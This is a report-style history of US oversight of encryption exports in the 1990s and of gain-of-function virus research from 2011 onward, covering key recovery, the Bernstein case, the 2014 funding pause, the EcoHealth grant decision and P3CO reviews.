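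Officials now considered a company's promises as well as the danger of its product. If two companies submitted equally strong 56-bit programs, only the one that had promised to build key recovery into later products would get permission to export. Those products would probably reach Americans too, as the weak export versions had, although Congress had never required key recovery at home. In September 1997 FBI director Louis Freeh told senators that key recovery should be built into all encryption products made in or imported into the country, but Gore said this was the FBI's view and not a change in policy.

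Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed a key recovery alliance in October 1996, and it grew to more than fifty. Jarvis and Martin could not establish whether the members intended to deliver key recovery. Jim Bidzos, who ran RSA, belonged to the alliance but wrote in the *New York Times* in September 1997 that key recovery was like handing the government "the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". He later recalled that some members simply hadn't wanted to say no. A large company could easily produce the development plan and six-monthly progress reports required for 56-bit exports. This was probably harder for a small company, just as it had been harder for one to pay for legal advice.

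### Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein had meanwhile challenged the permission system itself. As a student at Berkeley, he noticed that the export rules covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly turn back into the file. He thought the distinction absurd because a programmer could easily build a cipher out of a hash function, and he wrote a program called Snuffle to show how. Its human-readable source code filled fewer than four printed pages, and Snuffle could not encrypt anything until someone added a hash function.

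Bernstein wanted to publish the code, an academic paper about it and instructions in English. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, it replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. He sued in February 1995. That June the department said that its rules did not cover the paper after all.

Bernstein's main argument was that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from publishing until an official gives permission. American courts presume that such rules violate the First Amendment. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that source code was speech. In December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she held that the State Department's licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. But Clinton had ordered the transfer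 to Commerce three weeks earlier, so Bernstein had to start again by challenging the new rules.

Under those rules, officials decided case by case whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy, with no more precise standard to follow. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997) struck down these rules too, finding their procedural protections "woefully inadequate".

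The government appealed and lost by two votes to one in May 1999. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the majority reasoned in three steps:

- Cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence to publish it restrains scientific expression.
- The licensing standard was so broad that it gave officials "boundless discretion". Scientists might censor themselves even if officials never abused that power.
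- A system of this kind can be lawful only with strict safeguards, including a short deadline and prompt review by a court. Officials could escape the 90-day deadline by referring a case to the president, and applicants had no access to a court at all.

Justice Department lawyers had made a similar objection to the arms rules in 1978. In court, the department now argued that it was controlling what the code did, regardless of any ideas it expressed, because source code can be turned into a working program with a few keystrokes. The majority answered that code could have a practical function and still be protected as speech. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought that most people who exported encryption code wanted to give others a tool, not discuss it. He thought Bernstein could still have argued that the rules were unlawful as applied to his own academic work, but should not have been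 able to overturn them for everyone. Judge Myron Bright voted with the majority but acknowledged the force of Nelson's objection.

The majority called its ruling narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it expressed no opinion on object code, the compiled form in which companies usually sell their programs. Academics who wanted to publish source code therefore had more to gain from the decision than companies such as Microsoft.

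The decision lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, a majority of the active judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government changed the rules again in January 2000, so the court sent the case back to Patel without rehearing it. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 Patel ruled that he lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*).

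So the Bernstein case left no binding precedent, since one trial judge's ruling does not bind another. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* still calls Patel's 1997 decision the leading case on encryption and free speech, but other courts ruled differently. The State Department refused to let the programmer Phil Karn export a diskette of source code from a textbook that had already sold more than 1,500 copies overseas. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed Karn's challenge. Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, also lost at first, but in April 2000 a different federal appeals court ruled in his case that source code is protected speech. That ruling set a precedent in the court's region, but it left open whether the export rules were lawful because they had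 just changed.

The government thus twice replaced its rules while Bernstein was winning his case against them. It had other reasons, but as a result no appeals court made a lasting ruling on whether officials could have such wide discretion over the publication of code.

### From 56 bits to any length

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had sponsored Bernstein's lawsuit, showed that it could break a 56-bit key for less than $250,000. Two months later, when 56-bit keys no longer offered much protection, the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery.

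The administration also tried to get other governments to adopt limits. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods that each country should control. The lists had exempted mass-market encryption software, so American companies complained that they faced restrictions their competitors did not. In December 1998, at American urging, the 33 members agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits and most other encryption with keys longer than 56 bits.

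This extended an American policy abroad, but only loosely. Riebe and colleagues note that the arrangement is not legally binding and that each government applies the lists through its own laws. Israel, which had a strong encryption industry, was not a member, and software in the public domain remained exempt. The members dropped the 64-bit limit two years later, after the United States had largely given up its own.

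The American reversal came in September 1999, and the rules took effect on 14 January 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) describes the successive terms, which excluded seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism:

| Rules issued | What companies could export | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | Keys up to 56 bits | One review, plus progress towards key recovery |
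| December 1996 | Keys of any length | Key recovery already built in |
| December 1998 | Keys up to 56 bits | One review |
| December 1998 | Keys of any length | Sale to certain users, such as American companies' subsidiaries, insurers and medical users |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length | One review and reports on exports; sales to foreign governments still needed a licence |

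The 2000 rules also freed openly published source code that carried no royalties. Both companies and privacy groups had criticised an earlier draft for leaving this provision out.

### Why the government gave way

Jarvis and Martin provide the best evidence on the government's motives. They interviewed eleven people involved in the dispute, including former officials, lobbyists and cryptographers, and concluded that the technology industry's objections were the main reason key escrow failed. Bruce McConnell, who helped run the White House's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Microsoft led much of the lobbying through trade associations, and Bidzos used the lobbyists of RSA's many customers.

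The industry mainly argued that foreigners would not buy encryption if the American government held a key to it. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at whether this was true. He thought products might have sold if the keys were held in the customer's own country, but the NSA had no credibility as a judge of markets. The industry's argument grew stronger in 1997, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow and the European Commission expressed strong reservations about it. American companies would then have had to sell products with escrow in competition with foreign products without it.

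Eleven people's memories of events more than twenty years earlier are thin evidence, and Bidzos was describing the success of his own campaign. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed with the others and thought the court rulings were the main cause, but McConnell said the papers sent to senior officials never treated the lawsuits as important to key escrow policy. Jarvis and Martin also place the end of key escrow around 1997, more than two years before the general relaxation. Their findings help explain the 2000 rules but can't settle what caused them.

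Companies supported their case with counts of foreign products. In 1993 the Software Publishers Association found 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. By 1997 Trusted Information Systems had counted 656 foreign products from 29 countries, and 963 American ones. A George Washington University survey in June 1999 found more than 800 foreign products from 35 countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption.

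These numbers show that foreign buyers had alternatives, but not that the controls were ruining American companies. If the first two surveys are comparable, the number of American products grew about sevenfold in four years, while the number of foreign ones grew less than fivefold. The counts also didn't measure sales or quality. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute estimated that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002, including indirect effects such as slower growth in other industries.

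Foreign products may have changed minds in the government for a different reason. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Jarvis and Martin that if people were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better for them to buy it from Americans than from Israeli, Russian or French companies whose products the government knew nothing about. On this view, controls strict enough to drive customers abroad would deprive the NSA of information as well as costing companies money.

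Free software had less influence at the time. Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an encryption program, in 1991. It spread around the world despite the export rules and led to a criminal investigation of Zimmermann that ended without charges. But ordinary people found PGP very hard to use, and Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI, said it had "no impact at all" on key escrow.

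Congress probably mattered more than Jarvis and Martin's interviewees acknowledged. In 1999 a House bill to relax the controls had 257 sponsors, well over half the chamber. Its passage wasn't certain, since five committees had approved conflicting versions and two would have strengthened the president's power over exports. Still, the Clinton administration had reason to fear a law it could not adjust later. The Bush administration had made its 1992 concession to the software industry under a similar threat.

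On balance, industry pressure best explains why the government freed retail products, and the failure of key escrow left officials without a workable alternative. Bernstein's case better explains the treatment of open source code, because the appeal ruling had protected source code. The timing fits, but no one has shown that officials wrote the provision because of the ruling.

Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this was influence but probably not capture. The companies meant to change the policy and succeeded, but they pushed it in the direction an independent National Research Council committee had recommended in 1996. Someone who defined the public interest solely as protecting the government's ability to intercept messages could disagree.

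### Who gained

Large software companies gained the most, because they could sell one product with strong encryption almost everywhere. The Commerce Department decided whether a product qualified as "retail" based on its functions, how it was distributed and how many copies it sold. The sales criterion favored established sellers, since newcomers had no sales to show. This advantage seems incidental, as there is no sign that large companies asked for the criterion to exclude small ones.

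Open-source developers gained the right to publish their code online, which Bernstein had sought for years, but they had to send the government a copy or the web address. Privacy groups were less satisfied than the computer industry. They complained that the remaining rules were ambiguous and too cumbersome for individuals, and that a later administration could reverse the changes because Congress had not put them into law.

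A federal advisory committee reported in 1998 that the controls had already helped encryption firms in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel. American software companies were forming partnerships with such firms so that customers could add foreign encryption to American programs. The export rules covered source code on a disk but not on paper, so Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company, arranged for a Swiss company to write its own version of PGP from a printed book. A Dutch firm sold the result.

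The NSA could no longer keep strong encryption out of ordinary exports, but it could still monitor them. Companies still had to submit most products for a technical review before exporting them, and they sent the NSA a copy of the paperwork. Riebe and colleagues report that the review took 30 days and that most exporters needed it until 2010. After that, a company could register with the Commerce Department and the NSA and report its sales once a year.

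The agency could also weaken encryption without an applicant's cooperation. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 described a secret programme to defeat commercial encryption, partly by inserting weaknesses into products and standards. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the NSA may have invested more in such work because it had lost the public argument. In a 2024 post on the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein disputes that this work began in 2000, citing Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970, and the NSA helped to rig its machines. Covert sabotage gave companies and users even less opportunity to contest the agency's decisions than the licensing office had.

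### Export-grade encryption in 2015

The export limits also survived in software. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the website's server first agree on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s servers had to offer deliberately weak methods, known as export-grade, so that people with the export versions of American browsers could connect. One such method used 512-bit RSA keys, which are weak because RSA needs much longer keys than ordinary ciphers do. Bernstein writes that 95 percent of secure web connections in the late 1990s were limited to keys of that size. After 2000 hardly anyone needed the weak methods, but many programs and servers kept supporting them.

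In March 2015 researchers announced an attack they called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server could trick them into using an export-grade RSA key, even though both supported much stronger ones. The attacker could then break the weak key with a few hours of rented computing and read or alter the traffic. Scans by computer scientists at the University of Michigan found that about 37 percent of web servers with certificates trusted by browsers, including the server for the NSA's public website, would accept export-grade RSA.

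The Logjam attack, announced that May, did much the same to Diffie-Hellman key exchange, another common way for a browser and server to agree on a secret key. About 8 percent of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable. Logjam exploited a flaw in the connection protocol itself, whereas FREAK depended on mistakes in particular browsers and other programs.

Both percentages refer to servers that an attacker could have exploited, not to actual break-ins, and software makers soon released fixes. Programmers and website operators also share responsibility, since they had had fifteen years to remove the weak methods. But the methods existed only because the government had once required them for export, and in 2015 they endangered Americans as well as the foreigners they were designed for.

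## The pause on gain-of-function research, 2011 to 2017

The encryption controls gave the most influence to an agency that wanted to keep a technology from spreading. In research on dangerous viruses, the agency that decided what could go ahead usually wanted the research to continue. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded much of the work and its leaders thought it valuable, but they also decided which experiments were too risky to fund.

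The argument began over H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but kills a large share of those it infects. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, separately altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. NIH had funded both studies. Fouchier sent his results to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

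### A request to two journals

That autumn the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts who advise the government on research that others could misuse, read both manuscripts. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members wanted the public to know that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat, but feared that the full methods would let someone else make the altered virus. They recommended publishing the papers without those details. In December the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, asked the journals to withhold the details (Medical Xpress, 2012), though the editors could have refused.

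The NIH had paid for the work, and on 30 December its director, Francis Collins, defended it in the *Washington Post* with Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, and their colleague Gary Nabel. Their article was titled "A flu virus risk worth taking", and Gounder discusses it in *Fauci hearing fact-check*.

After Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers and supplied more data, the board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March 2012 and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some clarifications. The majority thought nobody could soon misuse the revised papers and that health officials might use them to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States withheld useful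 findings. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper still contained directly usable instructions, and doubted that existing surveillance was good enough to benefit from it soon.

Michael Imperiale, a board member, remembers Collins and Fauci arguing for publication, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). In April Collins and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the board's advice and told the journals so. Outsiders could not check the classified evidence or the new data, but the board published its votes, reasons and the minority's objections.

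Flu researchers had meanwhile announced their own 60-day moratorium on certain H5N1 experiments early in 2012. They extended it to give governments time to write guidelines, and it lasted about a year. Like the biologists before Asilomar, they chose the scope of their halt and could end it when they liked. But they did not control American public funding for further experiments. NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) recounts that the health department adopted a framework in February 2013 for deciding whether to fund work that might make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals.

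### The terms of the 2014 pause

Two accidents at federal laboratories reopened the dispute in the summer of 2014. According to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, as many as 75 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were exposed to anthrax, and Food and Drug Administration staff found 16 forgotten vials of smallpox in storage. Both accidents made it harder to argue that the best laboratories did not make mistakes, although neither involved gain-of-function research.

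Scientists formed two opposing groups that July. The Cambridge Working Group, whose founders included the Rutgers microbiologist Richard Ebright, wanted researchers to curtail experiments that could create new pandemic viruses until there was an objective assessment of the risks. Scientists for Science, whose members were mostly virologists, replied that laboratories could do such work safely under existing rules and that it was necessary for understanding disease.

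On 17 October 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The pause covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to give one of these viruses "enhanced pathogenicity and/or transmissibility in mammals via the respiratory route" (U.S. Government, 2014). Pathogenicity is the ability to cause disease. Studies of naturally occurring viruses could continue unless they were likely to have the same effect.

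This scope was broad because it referred to all mammals. It could cover adapting a human virus to grow in mice for a drug test, which might make the virus more harmful to mice but no worse for people. The advisory board later classed such experiments among those that posed no significant risk. The scope also left out every other pathogen, which made it narrow in that respect.

In November, the U.S. Government (2014) issued official answers to common questions, which partly clarified what the pause covered. It did not cover computer models or experiments on isolated genes. It applied to any influenza virus, including mild ones. The answers did not specify whether "SARS viruses" included the many related viruses found in bats.

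Researchers with private money received only a request to pause voluntarily, which they could ignore without breaking any rule. NIH stopped research it was already funding under contract, but asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. Grantees who declined risked losing money, because under NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) the agency would also withhold "continuation funding", the later instalments of an existing grant.

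NIH program officials judged whether a project fell under the pause, and could help the scientist redirect the work to experiments outside it. The leader of a covered project could ask for an exemption if the research was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". NIH staff reviewed the request first. If they thought it met that standard, they passed it to the head of NIH, who made the final decision in writing.

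The agency that funded a project therefore decided both whether the pause covered the project and whether to exempt it. Neither the announcement nor the official answers mentioned an outside reviewer or an appeal. Staff could also deny an exemption request without the head of the agency seeing it.

Only the government could end the pause, and it promised to do so once it had adopted a new policy. It expected this to take less than a year, but the pause lasted 38 months, until the health department adopted a new review framework on 19 December 2017.

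### Eighteen projects or twenty-one

Published counts of the affected projects differ. By November 2014, NIH had identified 18 projects that the pause might cover and had written to their lead scientists, but it warned that the number could change as it learned the details. By late December, it had let some MERS and flu studies resume (Root, *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies*, 2014).

In August 2022, Ebright told a Senate subcommittee that the government had paused 18 projects and let at least 7 resume "almost immediately" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Revisiting Gain of Function Research*, 2023). Collins had given reporters higher figures when the pause ended, saying that 21 projects had been paused and that 10 of them eventually got money through case-by-case exemptions (Scientific American, *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*).

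The two accounts are compatible if Ebright counted NIH's first list and the early releases, while Collins counted everything over three years. NIH would then have added three projects to the list and released at most three more after the first group. This is an inference from the dates, since neither account names the projects. NIH released at least 39 percent of the projects by Ebright's figures and 48 percent by Collins's.

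Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that all ten exemptions went to flu or MERS work and quotes Collins as saying the other 11 projects were "probably obsolete". Some of the exemptions may have corrected an overly broad scope, if they covered work such as adapting MERS to mice. But an exemption was supposed to require urgent need, and without published reasons, outsiders could not tell whether NIH had applied that standard strictly or had exempted projects because it thought they were harmless.

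Collins said that NIH had continued to assess and fund some gain-of-function experiments throughout the period.

### The EcoHealth decision

A project that NIH never paused became the most disputed case. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied how diseases pass from wildlife to people, had held a grant for research on bat coronaviruses since May 2014. The money came from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that Fauci ran, and EcoHealth passed some of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The fullest official account is *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit of the grant by the HHS Office of Inspector General.

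On 28 May 2016, after reading EcoHealth's annual progress report, two NIAID officials wrote that the research might fall under the pause and asked for more information. EcoHealth planned to build chimeras, viruses assembled from parts of two or more others, using relatives of the SARS and MERS viruses. Its partners in Wuhan would then test whether the chimeras could infect cells and mice.

EcoHealth replied on 8 June that the MERS-like chimeras were highly unlikely to cause disease. It offered to stop the experiments and tell NIAID if any chimera grew much faster than expected. On 7 July NIAID ruled that the pause did not apply, because nobody could reasonably expect the work to make the viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also wrote EcoHealth's offer to stop into the grant as a condition. EcoHealth had supplied both the forecast NIAID relied on and the main safeguard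 in case that forecast was wrong.

The public first learned in 2025 how NIAID staff had reached this decision, from emails that U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of such research, obtained by suing NIH. The group's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes an informal committee of more than a dozen people who discussed the project by email for about a week. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, had argued that "SARS-like" viruses were not SARS and so were outside the pause. He had also disclosed that the Wuhan laboratory had built two such chimeras in September 2015, eleven months after the pause began.

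One branch chief agreed that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause". She thought the potential for gain of function lay in the MERS experiments, but she was satisfied with the promise to stop. Three colleagues replied that they agreed or had no concerns. After the approval went out, one of the three asked whether the Wuhan laboratory's safety level needed separate approval. A colleague who managed the grant answered by citing the institute's standing as a major virology centre that worked with the World Health Organization.

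NIH has maintained that the project was outside the pause, and both Fauci and Daszak told Congress the same. Ebright told the senators that NIH had failed to flag a project that plainly met the definition, and later called the branch chief's reading a "deliberate misrepresentation". The emails suggest that busy people accepted a plausible answer from a grantee they trusted, and do not show an intent to deceive.

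"SARS viruses" could mean only the virus that caused the outbreak of 2002 to 2004, or that virus and its close relatives. The wording also required a judgment about what officials could reasonably anticipate. NIAID's staff decided both questions, and nobody outside the agency had a chance to argue for a stricter reading before the work went ahead.

Later results made the decision look worse. NIH concluded that one of EcoHealth's reports showed a virus growing more than ten times as much as the natural strain, and that EcoHealth should have notified NIAID immediately. EcoHealth disputed that the experiment showed enhanced growth and argued that it had reported it a year earlier. The report was due in September 2019, but NIH did not ask for it until July 2021, and EcoHealth submitted it that August. The inspector general blamed both organisations for the delay and found no evidence that NIH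 had explained what "immediate" notice meant.

The case against the procedure is stronger than the case against the 2016 ruling, because the safeguard depended on the grantee to report bad news and on the funder to notice when a report was missing. The auditors did not examine whether the ruling was scientifically correct, and a surprising result does not prove that the earlier forecast was unreasonable.

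None of this settles where COVID-19 came from. U.S. Right to Know itself reports that the viruses in these experiments were too genetically different from the pandemic virus to have been its source, and that no one has proved either a natural or a laboratory origin.

The case also fits poorly with regulatory capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. EcoHealth argued for its own project, as any applicant would, and there is no sign that it influenced the wording of the pause. NIAID had its own reasons to want the research to continue, so it didn't need an outside interest to push it to read the pause leniently.

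### The public debate over policy

While NIH staff handled projects by email, the government held an unusually open debate about its policy. It asked the NSABB, which had not met for two years, to advise on it. NSABB's *Working Paper on Gain of Function Studies* (2015) reports five public meetings between October 2014 and January 2016. The National Academies of Sciences, which advise the government, also held two public symposia, one early on and one in March 2016. Anyone could watch the board's January 2016 meeting online, download the slides and send in comments.

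The board's membership had changed since the H5N1 dispute. Imperiale and the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, who were members during the dispute, were not voting members in January 2016, though Imperiale spoke at that month's meeting as an outside expert. The membership list doesn't include reasons for departures, so it isn't evidence that officials chose members who would agree with them.

An NIH office also administered the board, managed the whole deliberation and supervised the consultants who studied the risks. According to the minutes of the board's January meeting (NSABB, 2016), one member, Kenneth Berns, acknowledged NIH's "vested interest" in the research continuing and asked who else should oversee it. Alta Charo, a law professor, suggested that the White House science office convene people to advise on projects before funding decisions. An audience member proposed a single oversight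 body modeled on the regulator of nuclear plants. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, objected that institutions that both fund and conduct the research have a conflict of interest and make their decisions in secret.

The debate seems to have changed the board's advice. In January its working group proposed extra review only for experiments that could produce a virus that spread easily, caused severe disease and was likely to resist control measures. Relman argued for dropping the last condition, because a highly transmissible new virus would be dangerous whether or not existing measures worked against it. The group's May draft no longer listed resistance separately, although the virus still had to be capable of "uncontrollable spread".

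The May draft was also stricter in other ways. It added a finding that some studies should not take place at all, and recommended that the government seek ways to oversee privately funded work. It proposed an outside advisory body, designed for transparency, to keep the policy under review, but did not give that body the power to decide individual cases.

### What the risk study could not measure

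NIH had commissioned a study of about 1,000 pages from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to assess the experiments' risks and benefits for the board. The firm modelled three steps: a laboratory worker becomes infected, the infection escapes local control, and a pandemic follows. It found that a modified flu virus that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of those infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain yet identified, which supported the critics. It also found that some gain-of-function methods were the only effective way to develop enough good seasonal flu vaccine, which supported the virologists.

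The study could not estimate the absolute likelihood of an accident because laboratories had recorded too little data. It mostly compared the risk from a modified virus with the risk from a natural one, a ratio that can mislead because the added risk also depends on the starting risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's work on one natural virus has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic. A change that multiplies this risk by ten adds nine chances in a million. If work on another virus has a one-in-a-thousand chance, a change that only doubles it adds a thousand chances in a million, more than a hundred times as much. Yet the board's working group warned that a doubling might fall within the study's margin of uncertainty.

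The choice of natural virus mattered for the same reason. For pandemic flu, Gryphon used the 1918 strain, which was so dangerous that hardly any modification could make it look much worse. The firm justified this choice by saying that the government already permitted research on that strain. Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, replied that the strain should not become the threshold of acceptable risk. The full report also let readers choose other strains for comparison.

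Gryphon described the benefits without estimating how likely they were, so nobody could compare them directly with the risks. Much of the evidence for the benefits came from interviews. When Relman asked whether the firm had spoken to scientists who avoided gain-of-function methods, a member of its team said that all the interviewees used both gain-of-function and alternative methods. Scientists who used only the alternatives had not responded strongly to interview requests. Inglesby thought Gryphon's account of the benefits mainly reflected the opinions of people who favoured the research.

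Virologists also objected to the study. Fouchier said that it ignored the extra safety measures in laboratories such as his, and that no one had recorded an infection with these viruses there or elsewhere. Kanta Subbarao, a flu researcher at NIH, thought it understated the danger of leaving public health research undone and ignored the losses caused by the pause. These objections partly offset those of the critics, but together they meant that the study could not settle how much risk was worth taking.

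### Open rules and closed cases

The public could watch experts debate the definition of dangerous research online, but could not see how NIH applied the existing definition to individual grants. NIH had some reasons for confidentiality, because applications contain unpublished ideas and a detailed explanation of why a virus is dangerous may itself be dangerous. But it could still have published a list of paused projects with a short explanation of each exemption. The board had done something similar in 2012, when it held a closed meeting on two sensitive papers and then published its votes and reasons.

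Supporters of restriction wanted to change both the general policy and how officials decided individual cases. Scientific American reported in 2014 that Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, planned to tell the board at its first meeting that the government needed an objective tool for assessing each project. Inglesby wanted the government to fund the riskiest experiments only if a disinterested party could make a highly compelling case for them. By 2017 Lipsitch was arguing that the restrictions should also cover privately funded work. He had calculated that the risk of a laboratory infection starting a pandemic was higher than people recognised, and he thought human error was a greater threat than faulty equipment.

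Paul Duprex of Boston University, a member of Scientists for Science, told CIDRAP that the pause had left colleagues in limbo and that they had spent much of their time justifying their work (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). He hoped reviews would be quick and not too bureaucratic. Imperiale agreed that the federal government should oversee the research, since a university might lack the expertise, but warned that good scientists would leave the field if the barriers were too high.

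The pause also held back established laboratories. NIH had approved flu proposals from Fouchier and then put them on hold, and in December 2017 he hoped to resubmit them. Kawaoka's group had used a system without live virus to keep studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, and now planned to send NIH a proposal for the live-virus experiments that the agency's pause had prevented.

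## Case-by-case review of pathogen research, 2017 to 2025

The US health department (HHS) ended the funding pause in December 2017 by adopting Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), a procedure for judging risky proposals one at a time. P3CO followed *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had issued that January. Any agency could end its own halt once it had a review consistent with the guidance. Only HHS set one up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

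### From application to decision

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) applied to research "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. A potential pandemic pathogen had to be likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to be highly virulent, meaning it causes serious illness or death. It counted as enhanced if it was produced by making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Viruses found in nature did not count, however dangerous. The framework also exempted surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing viruses, and vaccine work, such as producing fast-growing strains.

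A proposal went through five steps:

1. A scientist applied to NIH, and expert reviewers judged the proposal's scientific merit.
2. If an NIH institute was considering funding the project, its staff decided whether the work fell within the framework's scope. At NIAID, the infectious disease institute, a program officer picked out possible cases and a committee of the institute decided which to refer.
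3. The institute sent those proposals to HHS with an analysis of the risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks.
4. A committee of HHS officials advised the institute to fund the project, to reject it, or to fund it with changed experiments or extra safeguards.
5. The institute made the final decision, wrote any conditions into the grant, and reported the outcome to HHS and the White House.

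The HHS committee used eight criteria. They required, among other things, that the benefits to society justify the risks, that no safer method could answer the question equally well, and that the laboratory had shown it could work safely and respond to accidents. The committee was to advise against any project that did not meet all eight. None of the criteria contained a number, so the committee had to decide how much risk a given benefit justified.

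The institute could ignore the advice. HHS officials later explained that the National Security Council had decided, while the White House was preparing its guidance, that only the funding agency could award money and attach conditions to it. The framework gave scientists no right to appeal.

### The power to refer

Most of the power lay in the second step, because the HHS committee could review only what a funder sent it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One expert told GAO that some people might take it to mean that an experiment was more likely than not to produce a dangerous pathogen, and others that it was certain to. An experiment with a 30 percent chance of producing one would go unreviewed under either reading.

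Officials at HHS and the CDC acknowledged that the wording of the criteria was open to interpretation, while those at NIH called the criteria well defined. In its own guidance, NIAID had nevertheless told staff to refer a project when in doubt. This cautious policy applied only to the funder's staff.

By September 2022, nearly five years after HHS adopted the framework, NIAID had referred three projects and the rest of NIH had referred none. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* treats the low number as a sign that NIH was holding projects back. Mary Denigan-Macauley, who led the GAO audit, made the narrower point that without a consistent definition, nobody could be sure HHS was seeing every project it should. The number proves little by itself, because although the 2014 pause affected more projects, its scope included all mammals,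 while the 2017 framework was concerned only with people.

EcoHealth Alliance's bat coronavirus grant shows how much depended on the funder's interpretation of the framework. NIH officials told the GAO that the grant fell outside the framework for two reasons. The bat viruses had not been shown to infect humans, so they were not potential pandemic pathogens, and nobody expected the experiments to make them more virulent or transmissible in humans. The first reason is weak because the framework's definition covered what an experiment would produce, whatever pathogen it started with. The second is a proper reason under the framework, but it was a forecast that the HHS committee never had the chance to dispute.

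The White House guidance had encouraged departments to put oversight in offices that did not report to the head of the agency proposing to fund the work. HHS did this for the P3CO committee, which its preparedness office coordinated, but not for the referral of cases to the committee. Like the NSA in encryption licensing, the committee formally only gave advice, but the funding agency it advised also chose which cases it reviewed.

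### Four projects in seven years

The committee reviewed four projects in all. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the HHS office that coordinated the reviews, gives these outcomes in ASPR's *Research Reviews*:

| Referred | Project | The committee's advice | What NIAID did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu might spread through the air | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019 |
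| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread among mammals | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019 |
| 2019 | Part of a programme of influenza research centres | Risky parts not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the other parts |
| 2024 | Not disclosed | Risky parts not acceptable as proposed | Funded nothing |

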